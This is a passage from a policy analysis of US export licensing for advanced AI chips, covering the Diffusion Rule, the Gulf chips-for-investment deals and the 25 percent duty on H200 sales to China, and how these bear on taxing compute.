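Those are also the countries most exposed to retaliation. Between 2019 and 2021 the United States investigated digital services taxes in France, Britain, Italy and other countries. These taxes fall on the local revenue of large technology companies. Wossnig recounts that the United States decided on 25 percent tariffs, then suspended them during international tax talks. In early 2025 the Trump administration ordered new investigations. Canada has since repealed its digital tax, and India has dropped its own.

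On 25 August 2025 President Trump went further and threatened countries that kept such taxes with both new tariffs and restrictions on exports of American chips. The chip restrictions are the more serious threat to a government that wants to tax compute, because they could cut off the compute it hopes to tax, while tariffs would hurt its exporters.

Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act together, and point out that the EU passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition. A large bloc would be harder to punish than a small country, and poorer countries that want the revenue are least able to act alone. But Canada and India both gave way, even though neither is small.

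A compute border charge might be easier to defend than a digital services tax if the country imposing it also taxed its own data centres at the same rate. American companies would still pay most of it, since they sell most of the compute. But a border charge, unlike a tax on local sales, can let them deduct tax paid at home. If the United States taxed compute at the same rate and gave no refund on exports, American data centres would owe nothing at the border.

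## US export licences for AI chips: country caps and investment conditions

The US government can credibly threaten to withhold chips because American law already lets it decide who can buy them. Sellers of advanced AI chips need a government licence for many destinations, and two administrations have repeatedly changed the list of destinations and the terms since 2022. The Biden administration tried to limit how much computing power each country could buy. The Trump administration dropped that plan and asked some large buyers to invest in the United States in return for chips, which is closer to a border charge.

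### How officials score a chip

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the licensing system. In October 2022 it began requiring licences for advanced AI chips bound for China. A chip needed a licence only if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 reached both thresholds, and Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which processed data just as fast but exchanged it at only 400 gigabytes per second.

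A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap by dropping the data-exchange test. Since then the main measure has been "total processing performance", or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 15,824. It can do about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers, so its score is nearly the same either way. If a chip's scores differ by bit length, the highest one counts.

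The second measure is performance density, which is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. It stops designers from splitting a powerful processor into several small ones that each fall below the TPP threshold. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19.

A chip falls into the stricter of two classes if it scores at least 4,800, or if it scores at least 1,600 and has a density of at least 5.92. The other class covers somewhat weaker chips. Nvidia designed the H20, another chip for China, to fall outside both classes. It scores 2,368 and has a density of 2.9, just under thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2. The government required licences for it anyway from April 2025.

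TPP is the closest thing to an official unit of compute, and a tax office could base a border charge on it. The charge on an H100 would then be 6.7 times the charge on an H20. That ratio would be too high for some uses, because the H20 has more memory, which often matters more than arithmetic when a company runs a finished model. Chip designers would also have the same reason to work around a tax formula as they had with the export thresholds.

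### What a licence decides

The exporter applies for the licence before shipping. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia can need an American licence.

Officials review licence applications with a published presumption of approval or refusal. Under the 2023 rule, they presumed they would refuse applications for China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and approve most applications for a wider group of countries that included the Gulf states. The presumption depends on ownership as well as location, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Ireland faces the same presumption as its parent. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved some chips for China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review.

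The government normally charges nothing for an export licence, and it can refuse a buyer however much they are willing to pay. Companies still bear the cost of understanding the rules. In comments on the 2022 rule, one group warned the Bureau of Industry and Security that smaller firms might turn down legal sales because they couldn't tell what the rule allowed. The agency disagreed that only a few experts could follow the rule, but it simplified the calculations.

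### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that extended the licence requirement to the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three tiers. Companies from 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would meet certain conditions. China and the other arms-embargoed countries remained under the existing restrictions. The rule capped chip exports to every other country.

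The cap was 790 million TPP of licensed chips per country for the whole of 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A country could get up to twice that if its government gave Washington suitable security assurances. Once a country reached its cap, officials would refuse further licences. The rule also created ways to buy chips outside the cap:

| Limit in a capped country | TPP | H100s, roughly |
|---|---|---|
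| Small orders without a licence, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| All licensed chips in the country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, with government assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One approved national operator, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| One approved national operator, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

An approved national operator was a data-centre company that had passed a security review for a particular country. Several could work in the same country, each with its own limit.

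Companies from the United States and its 18 listed allies could apply for a broader approval to build data centres in most of the world. They had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power within the allied group and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American cloud company with capacity equal to two million H100s could therefore have put the equivalent of 140,000 in Poland, nearly three times Poland's basic cap.

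The "country cap" mainly limited how many chips a local company could own without American approval of its security, not how many chips a country could have on its soil. If demand in Poland had exceeded the cap, the price of computing there would have risen and the approved operators would have collected the increase, whereas with a border charge a government would have collected some of it.

The agency justified the limits by citing credible reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips, and by arguing that even allies with good export controls posed some risk of theft. It also wanted time to understand each generation of AI models before the largest chip clusters spread around the world. It set the limits for national operators at about the cluster size that leading developers had needed a year earlier, so that an operator could train good models but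 not the best ones.

The rule controlled exports of models as well as chips. Exporters needed a licence for the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, unless anyone could download the model or it was no more capable than the best downloadable one. The rule placed no new limits on using models through an app or a paid API, so a company in Warsaw could still pay to use a model even if it could not obtain the weights.

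### Why the rule never took effect

The caps split the European Union. Only ten of its 27 members were on the list of allies. The European Commission objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The split also affected cloud services. A German company that bought chips under the exemption had to promise not to rent a Polish company enough of them to train one of the most advanced models. This would have been difficult to accept in the EU's single market, where companies expect to buy services freely across borders.

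Nvidia argued that the rule would weaken America's lead. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, later said it had pushed Gulf countries "into China's arms", according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025), a Bloomberg report. The evidence for this was thin in 2025. The Chinese company Huawei had offered customers in the United Arab Emirates a few thousand chips of an older model, but attracted little interest. Some officials in Trump's administration thought the small offer showed that Huawei couldn't supply many more. But a cap lasting until 2027 would have given Huawei time to catch up and capped countries a reason to help it.

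In May 2025, just before companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, leaving exporters unsure which parts still mattered. In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded them that firms with Chinese parent companies still needed licences wherever they were located, because that requirement predated the rule.

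*What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, an analysis by the law firm Jenner & Block, listed possible replacements for the rule, including direct deals with individual countries, a stricter worldwide licence without tiers, and controls aimed at South-East Asia. The administration has since tried versions of all three.

### Chips for investment in the Gulf

In May 2025 the United States and the UAE agreed on a plan for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The Star reported that Washington planned to approve up to 500,000 advanced chips a year for the country, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42. American cloud companies would own and run most of the rest. In return, the UAE would invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar of chips it received. It had also promised to invest $1.4 trillion there over ten years, but did not specify the investments.

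The Commerce Department issued the first licences in October 2025, for several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, only after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a matching amount. None of these chips were for G42. The timing of further licences depended partly on how the UAE's investments progressed, so the US could hold back later chips if the money didn't arrive.

The Commerce Department announced G42's approval on 19 November, according to Pietsch (2025) in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*. The department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The GB300 is a newer chip that does the work of several H100s. The statement mentions security and reporting conditions but no investment. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, did promise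 investment, saying the company would "continue to match in the US" what it built in the UAE, as The National reported in *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025).

Some American officials thought the United States got too little for raising the number of chips approved each year to 500,000, from about 100,000 in an earlier plan, especially in safeguards to keep chips and technology away from China. A weakness of accepting investment in return for a security risk is that a data centre in Texas makes chips less likely to reach the Chinese military only by giving its Emirati owner something to lose.

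### The draft rule of 2026

The administration then considered applying such terms generally. On 26 February 2026 a notice of a new rule appeared on a government website, and a week later Alper and Nellis of Reuters described a draft they had seen. The draft's terms depended on the size of the purchase and applied to allies too. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that the rule would require US permission for virtually all exports of AI chips.

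Under the draft, even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips might need a licence. An exemption would require the exporter to monitor the chips and the buyer to accept software that prevented anyone from linking them into a larger cluster. A foreign company that wanted up to 100,000 chips would need its government to give assurances to Washington. For up to 200,000, American export officials might also visit the site. Above that, Washington might require security guarantees or investment in American AI data centres.

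Reports differ on whether large buyers could choose between investment and security assurances. Reuters joined the two with "or", while Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule that would mandate investments* described investment as compulsory and security assurances as likely to be required too. Under Reuters' wording, a buyer whose government could offer strong guarantees might have avoided the investment.

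The Commerce Department confirmed that it was discussing ways to formalise the approach of the Gulf deals, but said it would not return to Biden's rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". The draft was in one respect broader than Biden's rule, which had spared close allies from most restrictions. Under the draft, a British company would have had to negotiate for a large cluster on the same terms as a Saudi one. Saif Khan, a former Biden official, told Reuters that the draft could help keep chips from reaching China. But he worried that the administration would use the licence requirements as leverage over allies, because they applied everywhere.

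The department withdrew the draft on 13 March, 15 days after the notice appeared. An official said it had only ever been a draft. A former official told Freifeld, also of Reuters, that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement inside the administration. Bloomberg's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) found no explanation on the government's website. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the draft is still a useful guide to American thinking. The parts about checking on buyers did return in another form in November.

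### What matching investment costs the buyer

The investment condition works like a payment in kind, which is a payment in goods, services or some other benefit instead of money. The buyer pays Nvidia for the chips, and must also do something that benefits the United States before the government allows the sale. The benefit goes to builders, electricity companies and local governments in places with new data centres, and the US Treasury gets no direct payment.

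Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* says that the UAE's terms "effectively doubled the price of the hardware". They did double the money the buyer needed at the start, but the buyer owns what it builds in America and can earn a return on it. The true cost is smaller:

cost of the condition = money invested − value of the investment to the buyer

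Suppose a company buys 200,000 chips at an assumed price of $50,000 each, for $10 billion, and must invest another $10 billion in an American data centre for ten years. If the data centre earns 6 percent a year and the company could have earned 8 percent elsewhere, it gives up $200 million a year. Discounted at 8 percent, ten years of those losses are worth about $1.3 billion today, so the investment condition costs the company about as much as a 13 percent tax on the chips.

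| Yearly return in America | Cost of the condition | As a tax on the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 8 percent | $0 | 0 percent |
| 6 percent | $1.3 billion | 13 percent |
| 4 percent | $2.7 billion | 27 percent |
| Total loss of the money | $10 billion | 100 percent |

If the investment returns a little over 4 percent, the condition costs the buyer about as much as the 25 percent US duty on chips passing through the country on their way to China. At 8 percent it costs the buyer nothing, but it may not gain the United States much either. A large investment fund that already planned to put $10 billion into American data centres can count that money towards the condition. The UAE, which has some of the world's largest investment funds, may have been in roughly this position, though nobody outside the deal can be sure.

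The investment condition costs a company much more if it has no spare money. If the company can raise only $10 billion and must match every dollar it spends on chips with a dollar of investment, it can buy $5 billion of chips instead of $10 billion. The condition therefore favours rich buyers, even when poorer ones would earn the same return.

The draft's threshold would also have given companies a strong incentive to stay below it. If the investment had to match the whole order, a company buying 199,999 chips would owe nothing, but buying one more would require it to invest $10 billion. Tom's Hardware reports that the draft counted the chips one organisation used in one country, so a company could have stayed below the threshold by putting half its chips in a neighbouring country or sharing a project with a partner.

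The investment condition could improve security. A company with $10 billion of property in Texas has more reason to obey American rules, because a court can seize the property. But the draft would have exempted a company with 150,000 GB300s and no American property, even though that many chips are more than enough to be dangerous in the wrong hands. As a security measure, the condition would have made more sense if it had depended on the risk the buyer posed.

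Requiring matching investment isn't strictly a border adjustment, because the United States has no compute tax for it to match. It is also much less predictable than the EU's carbon charge. While steel importers can look up the price of a certificate, chip buyers would have had to negotiate with officials who could ask for more.

### The rules in December 2026

The current rule for most of the world took effect on 19 November 2026. In Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the government formally removed the Diffusion Rule and restored the older list of countries that need licences. It then added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that chips will end up in China. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting other officials. (American regulations now write "super intelligence",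 or SI, where they used to write AI, because of an executive order.)

For those five countries, the rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States from the licence requirement if the exporter files reports. A Brazilian company therefore needs a licence to put H200s in São Paulo, while an American competitor there does not. Biden's rule also favoured American operators, but it let foreign companies earn similar treatment by passing a security review.

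The rule also covers rented computing. Chinese companies could already use American chips by renting time in data centres in other countries. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre that will supply more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, to companies with headquarters or parents in China or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that data centres run as one count together, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting a customer's work between them.

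The licence requirement still applies after delivery. If a data centre in Japan starts renting that much to a Chinese company next year, whoever makes the transfer needs a licence then. Data centres that were already doing so before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos to users, such as those used by online shops and social media companies.

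A government that taxed imported computing time would also need to identify the customers. The United States requires the companies that sell and run the chips to find out who their customers are and who owns those customers. This works because the companies want more American chips. A country that makes no chips would have less leverage over a foreign data centre that refused to report its sales.

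| Buyer or use | Licence needed in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Companies with a parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, anywhere | Yes |
| Companies in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and others on the restored list | Yes |
| Companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Yes, unless they are American |
| Data centres renting large amounts of computing to Chinese companies | Yes |
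| Other buyers in countries such as Poland | Generally no |

There are no country caps, and the November rule does not require investment. Matching investment remains part of the agreement with the UAE. Exports there still need licences, and the US government can ask for something in return for granting them.

The rule also removed the January 2025 licence category for AI model weights. It kept the worldwide reach of American law over advanced chips made abroad, and an exception that lets many companies receive chips for manufacturing or storage. Morrison Foerster calls the government's account of what data centres could legally do before November contestable, so operators that rented to Chinese companies before then can't be certain whether they broke the law. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and the government may change it afterwards.

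Countries that tolerate evasion could face extra licence requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security also lists restrictions on their exports to the United States as a possible penalty, which could block goods unrelated to AI chips, such as shoes or furniture.

### Helping American companies sell

The Commerce Department restricts some sales but promotes others through the American AI Exports Program, which began with an executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies put together packages that can include chips, data centres, models and applications, and the government helps them find foreign customers. The order requires the packages to comply with export controls, so companies in the programme still need any licences the controls require.

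By July 2026 the department had received 78 applications, three times as many as it had expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials warned at the time that they were short of staff. In November the department selected the first 33 packages and planned to open applications for particular foreign projects on 30 November, according to the Chinese news service 财联社's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia* (2026) notes that any assistance is still conditional under a federal notice.

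The programme's critics doubt that it changes much. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue that the government should use it to pursue American foreign policy goals, not just to approve deals that companies would make anyway. The Gulf investments raise the same concern. If the UAE would have put the money into American data centres anyway, the United States gave up its bargaining power over 500,000 chips a year for little in return.

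## The US charge on AI chips sold to China

The United States asked the UAE to invest in America in return for AI chips, but for sales to Chinese buyers it asked for a payment. In April 2025 it blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, and by December it was offering to allow sales of the far more powerful H200 in return for 25 percent of the proceeds. Since January 2026 it has charged the 25 percent as an import duty on chips that enter the United States only to be re-exported to China.

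### From a ban to a 25 percent charge

The licence requirement that the government imposed on the H20 in April 2025 at first worked as a ban. Three months later the government assured Nvidia that it could resume sales, according to Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from the H20 and AMD's equivalent, the MI308, in China as a condition of selling them there. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20 percent and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bargained him down.

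The deal had no visible legal basis. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors at the end of August that the government had not published a regulation codifying it, Fortune (2025) reported. There was also very little revenue to share. VectorShift, an AI company that summarises earnings calls, puts Nvidia's H20 sales at about $50 million in the quarter Nvidia reported that November, so the government's share would have been about $7.5 million.

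On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's score on the government's measure of processing power, so this was a much bigger concession than the one in August.

On 13 January, the Commerce Department announced the case-by-case licence reviews for the H200 and similar chips in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Trump signed the proclamation for the 25 percent duty the next day. Both measures took effect on 15 January.

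### Which chips owe the duty

The export rule and the duty define their chips differently. Pillsbury, a law firm, sets out both definitions. For the easier licence review, a chip must have a TPP (the government's processing score) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can move data to and from its memory. The duty covers only chips that fall inside one of two narrow windows:

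- a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with a bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second
- a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with a bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200

The H200 fits the first window and AMD's MI325X fits the second. No other chip falls under both the export rule and the duty, according to *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), an analysis by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

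| Chip | TPP, roughly | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Easier licence review? | 25 percent duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Yes | No |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No | No |

The duty does not apply to the older H100 because its memory is slower, although it processes data just as fast as the H200. Nvidia could in principle avoid the duty on the H200 by slowing its memory by 7 percent. But Nvidia would still need a licence, and CNAS assumes that officials will approve only the chips on which the government collects its 25 percent.

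### One chip's trip from Taiwan to China

Suppose Nvidia wants to sell Alibaba an H200 worth $30,000. It must first apply for an export licence and certify that the chip is on sale in the United States. It must also certify that exporting the chip will not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve them, and that Alibaba has procedures for screening the people who use its chips. Finally, Nvidia must confirm that the chip is not for military use and identify any remote customers based in China, Russia, Iran or several other countries.

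The volume cap applies at this stage too. Nvidia's total shipments of H200s to China and Macau cannot exceed half the number it has shipped for use in the United States. If it has shipped 1.7 million for US use, it can ship up to 850,000 to China and Macau.

TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan but cannot ship it directly to Alibaba under the easier review. As Goldstein, Sandberg-Zakian and colleagues (2026) point out in *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, that review covers only exports from the United States, not exports from other countries or transfers within China. Officials still presume they will refuse those. The chip therefore goes to the United States first, where the importer owes 25 percent of $30,000, or $7,500, when it enters.

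An independent American laboratory then checks that the chips perform as the licence application describes. It tests only a sample from each batch, so this chip may not be tested. The chip is then flown back across the Pacific.

| Stage | What applies | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|
| Before shipping | Licence and volume cap | $30,000 |
| Arrival in the United States | 25 percent duty | $37,500 |
| American laboratory | Test of a sample | $37,500, plus testing and freight |
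| Departure for China | No refund of the duty | The same |
| Arrival in China | Chinese import permission | The same |

Under a rule known as drawback, American customs normally refunds almost all the duty on goods that the importer later exports. The proclamation forbids drawback for these chips. If the same H200 went to a data centre in Ohio, the importer would owe no duty because the chip would qualify for an exemption for American users.

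Nvidia can add the $7,500 duty to Alibaba's bill or pay it out of its own profit. Nvidia reported a gross margin of about 75 percent in the autumn of 2026. At that margin, a $30,000 chip costs $7,500 to make, so Nvidia could pay the whole duty and still keep $15,000.

The government may collect less than 25 percent of the sale, because the duty depends on the value declared at customs rather than on what Alibaba pays. American customs law can exclude design work done in the United States from that value, and design accounts for much of an H200's price. If the importer could justify a value of $15,000, the duty would be $3,750, or 12.5 percent of the sale price.

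Pillsbury points out that companies might also save money by using a temporary bond. American law lets them import goods for testing duty-free under such a bond if they export the goods within a set time, and the H200's trip fits these terms fairly well. But a company that used the bond would defeat the purpose of the arrangement, and it would need the same government's approval for its next licence.

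### The ban on export taxes

The government goes to this trouble because Article I of the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The southern states depended on exporting crops such as tobacco and rice, and did not want a northern majority in Congress to tax those exports.

The Supreme Court has applied the ban strictly. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), it struck down a federal tax on insurance premiums as applied to insurance for goods on their way abroad, even though the tax did not single out exports. Two years later, in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.*, it rejected a harbour charge of 0.125 percent of a cargo's value, which the government had called a fee for using the ports. The Court agreed that the government can charge exporters for services they use, but held that the value of a ship's cargo is a poor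 measure of how much the ship uses the harbour.

Under that test, the government could charge Nvidia the cost of inspecting a chip, but a charge of a quarter of the chip's value looks like a tax. The 15 percent deal of August 2025 was especially vulnerable to that objection, because the companies would have paid it on the exports themselves. It also seemed to conflict with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which forbids the government from charging a fee to process a licence application.

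In principle, an import duty avoids both problems. Under Section 232, the President can restrict imports of a product once the Commerce Department finds that they threaten national security. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin* (1976), a case about imported oil, the Supreme Court held that this power includes charging import fees as well as setting quotas. The law sets no maximum rate.

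Fritz (2026), in *The Import Tariff That Acts Like an Export Tax*, argues that the result is an export tax, which the Constitution forbids. Tariffs normally protect domestic producers, but no American factory makes the H200 or the MI325X. Chips that stay in the country are exempt, and the chips that are taxed are there only because the export rule requires them to be tested in the US. The licence, the test and the duty are each ordinary enough alone, but together they make Nvidia pay the federal government for permission to sell abroad.

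There is a respectable case that the duty is constitutional. The chip is foreign-made and does enter the country, so the duty falls due before any export from the United States begins. In *Cornell v. Coyne* (1904), the Supreme Court upheld a manufacturing tax on cheese made for a foreign buyer because the Constitution protects goods from being taxed as exports, not from every earlier tax. Drawback is also a benefit that Congress chose to grant. The first Congress offered it in 1789 but kept 1 percent of the duty on re-exported goods.

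These precedents help the government less than they seem to. The cheese tax applied to all cheese of that kind, wherever it was sold, while the chip duty exempts almost everyone except exporters. The 1 percent that Congress kept was meant to cover the cost of handling the goods. A court would probably uphold the duty if it considered the duty alone, but the government would find it much harder to defend if the court also considered the exemptions and the compulsory test.

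Fritz doubted in January 2026 that any court would rule on the duty. Many exporters paid the harbour charge, so somebody was likely to sue, but this duty falls on two companies that need the government's goodwill for their next licence. Nvidia praised the policy as "a thoughtful balance". Fritz worried more that the government could use the same method on other goods. It could require medicines or rare earths to be tested in American laboratories before re-export, and charge a duty when they arrived.

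### How many chips China could buy

CNAS estimated that the volume cap would let China buy computing power equal to about 890,000 H200s. It started from an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million chips of the H200's generation by the end of 2025. CNAS assumed that two million of these were H200s, because the model went on sale later than the H100. It also assumed that American customers had bought 85 percent of the H200s, or 1.7 million, which puts the cap at 850,000. AMD's chips add the equivalent of about 40,000 more.

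The 85 percent share is the least certain number in the calculation. It comes from a survey of where the world's AI supercomputers were in early 2025. The survey covered all types of chip, and H200 buyers may have been spread differently. Each 10-point error in the share would change the estimated cap by about 100,000 chips. If officials also licensed the H100 and the other chips that the rule newly allows, CNAS's estimate would rise to 2.3 million.

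The cap also matters less than it appears to, because the administration that wrote it can change it. CNAS describes the rule as more a statement of current policy than a hard limit.

For comparison, CNAS expected China's own factories to produce the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, the average of two forecasts. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected a shortage of advanced memory to limit Huawei to 300,000 of its 910C chips, while Bloomberg expected 600,000 of those chips and 100,000 of a better model. Under CNAS's conversion, these forecasts equal roughly 230,000 and 550,000 H200s.

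| China's 2026 supply, in H200s | Low forecast | Average | High forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese factories | 230,000 | 390,000 | 550,000 |
| With 890,000 from the US | 1,120,000 | 1,280,000 | 1,440,000 |
| Increase | 4.9 times | 3.3 times | 2.6 times |

H200 exports would shrink America's lead over China in computing power. If the United States added the equivalent of 10 million H200s in a year (an illustrative figure), it would add about 26 times as much computing power as China would without imports. If China imported the full 890,000 H200s, the United States would add only about 8 times as much. The lead would recover if American computing power kept tripling each year, as CNAS says it historically has, and exports stayed at the cap. CNAS fears that exports wouldn't stay there, because chipmakers would use the H200 as a precedent for selling better chips.

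### The arguments over selling

No one argued for the sales more often than Huang. He said that China learned to make its own chips under the ban, and that the American assumption that it couldn't was "clearly wrong". HotHardware's *China Shifts Stance On NVIDIA H200 Chip Imports During CEO's Visit* also reports his view that America needs software developers everywhere to build on its technology. Programs written for Nvidia's chips do not run on Huawei's without extra work, so a Chinese company that keeps buying from Nvidia has less reason to switch. Huang also put the Chinese market for data-centre chips at about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift.

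Opponents answer that Chinese AI companies say a shortage of chips is the main thing holding them back. Moolenaar (2025), the Republican chair of the House select committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that China might gain access to millions of chips generations ahead of its own. At a hearing in January, witnesses doubted that China was about to overtake the United States but warned that the chips could speed up China's military plans (Nextgov, *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200*, 2026).

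The rule tries to address this by keeping the chips from the Chinese military, but CNAS doubts it can. Once a chip is in China, its owner can pass it on or rent out access to it over the internet. Chinese law also requires companies to help the security services, so the United States would be relying on Alibaba to report customers whom Beijing might want it to protect. CNAS cites a study of companies that had won several AI contracts from the Chinese military. Nearly three-quarters were civilian firms that reported no state ownership, so a rule that excludes military buyers would not exclude most of them.

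CNAS suggests requiring chips to verify their location. This would help catch a shipment that ended up in the wrong data centre, but it would not show who was using the chips remotely.

The licence records that Congress published in November 2026 support the critics. Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Nvidia's applications named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called suspected smuggling fronts. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD received approval for a combined 272,000 chips, 31 percent of the total, and all four are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. The Pentagon added some of the buyers to the list only after their licences were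 approved. Nvidia's spokesperson said the reviews took more than half a year and came with strict conditions.

The $7,500 duty does not address any of these risks, because paying it does not make a chip less useful to an army. The duty might discourage a few buyers, but the companies with the most ambitious plans are the most willing to pay.

Earlier in 2025, Moolenaar had proposed limiting sales to chips slightly better than the best China could mass-produce itself, and raising the limit as Chinese chips improved. This is partly consistent with Huang's argument, since Chinese companies would still have a reason to buy American chips, but they would gain little from each purchase. CNAS's figures imply that Huawei's 910C has about three-quarters of the H200's processing score, or roughly 12,000. If "slightly better" meant 10 percent, the limit would be about 13,200, and the H200 would be too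 powerful to sell to China.

A moving limit would be hard to operate. American officials would have to judge how many good chips Huawei could really make, and the two forecasts above differ by more than a factor of two. Whenever Huawei exaggerated its own chips, it would also help its customers get better American ones. And a limit on quality doesn't restrict quantity, so the proposal would still need something like the 50 percent cap.

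In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress more say in these decisions. The bill would require the administration to notify congressional committees 30 days before licensing exports of advanced chips to China or several other countries.

### Beijing's restrictions

China did not buy whatever it could, although both sides in Washington had mostly argued as if it would. In January 2026 Chinese customs officers reportedly told shipping agents that H200s could not enter the country, while other officials told technology companies to avoid buying them "unless necessary". Beijing published no ban. CNAS thinks the ambiguity was useful before a planned summit with Trump, because Beijing could tighten or loosen the restrictions without changing any law, and in the meantime Huawei's customers could not count on getting Nvidia chips.

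At the end of that month Beijing let ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent buy more than 400,000 H200s, according to TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026), a Reuters report. The approvals came with conditions, which a source cited by HotHardware said were so restrictive that customers had not placed orders. In late February an American export official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

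By May the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but none had arrived, according to Quartz (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick blamed Beijing, which he said was protecting its own chip industry, according to The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*. In July another official, Jeffrey Kessler, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that shipments had begun but were "very few", Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters reported.

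The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* (Goel, 2026) reports that Nvidia had about 500,000 in stock at the time, mainly for Chinese customers. That stock weakens the promise that sales to China would take nothing from American buyers, because TSMC makes the H200 with the same process as Nvidia's better chips. CNAS quotes TSMC's chief executive as saying that advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand.

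James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing also required each company to keep most of its American allowance of chips outside mainland China. This clashed with the American rule, which offers the easier review only for chips going to China or Macau and presumes refusal when a Chinese company wants them in a country such as Malaysia. Hong Kong was one place that could satisfy both governments, because it is outside the mainland but American export rules have treated it as part of China since 2020. Chinese authorities approved the use of H200s there, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China Allows Import of Nvidia H200 Chips to Mainland*.

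Beijing's caution weakens Huang's argument as much as it weakens the critics' forecasts. Selling chips can keep China dependent on American technology only if China accepts that dependence. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) cites Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, who says Beijing would rather build demand for its own chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia.

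### What the charge collected

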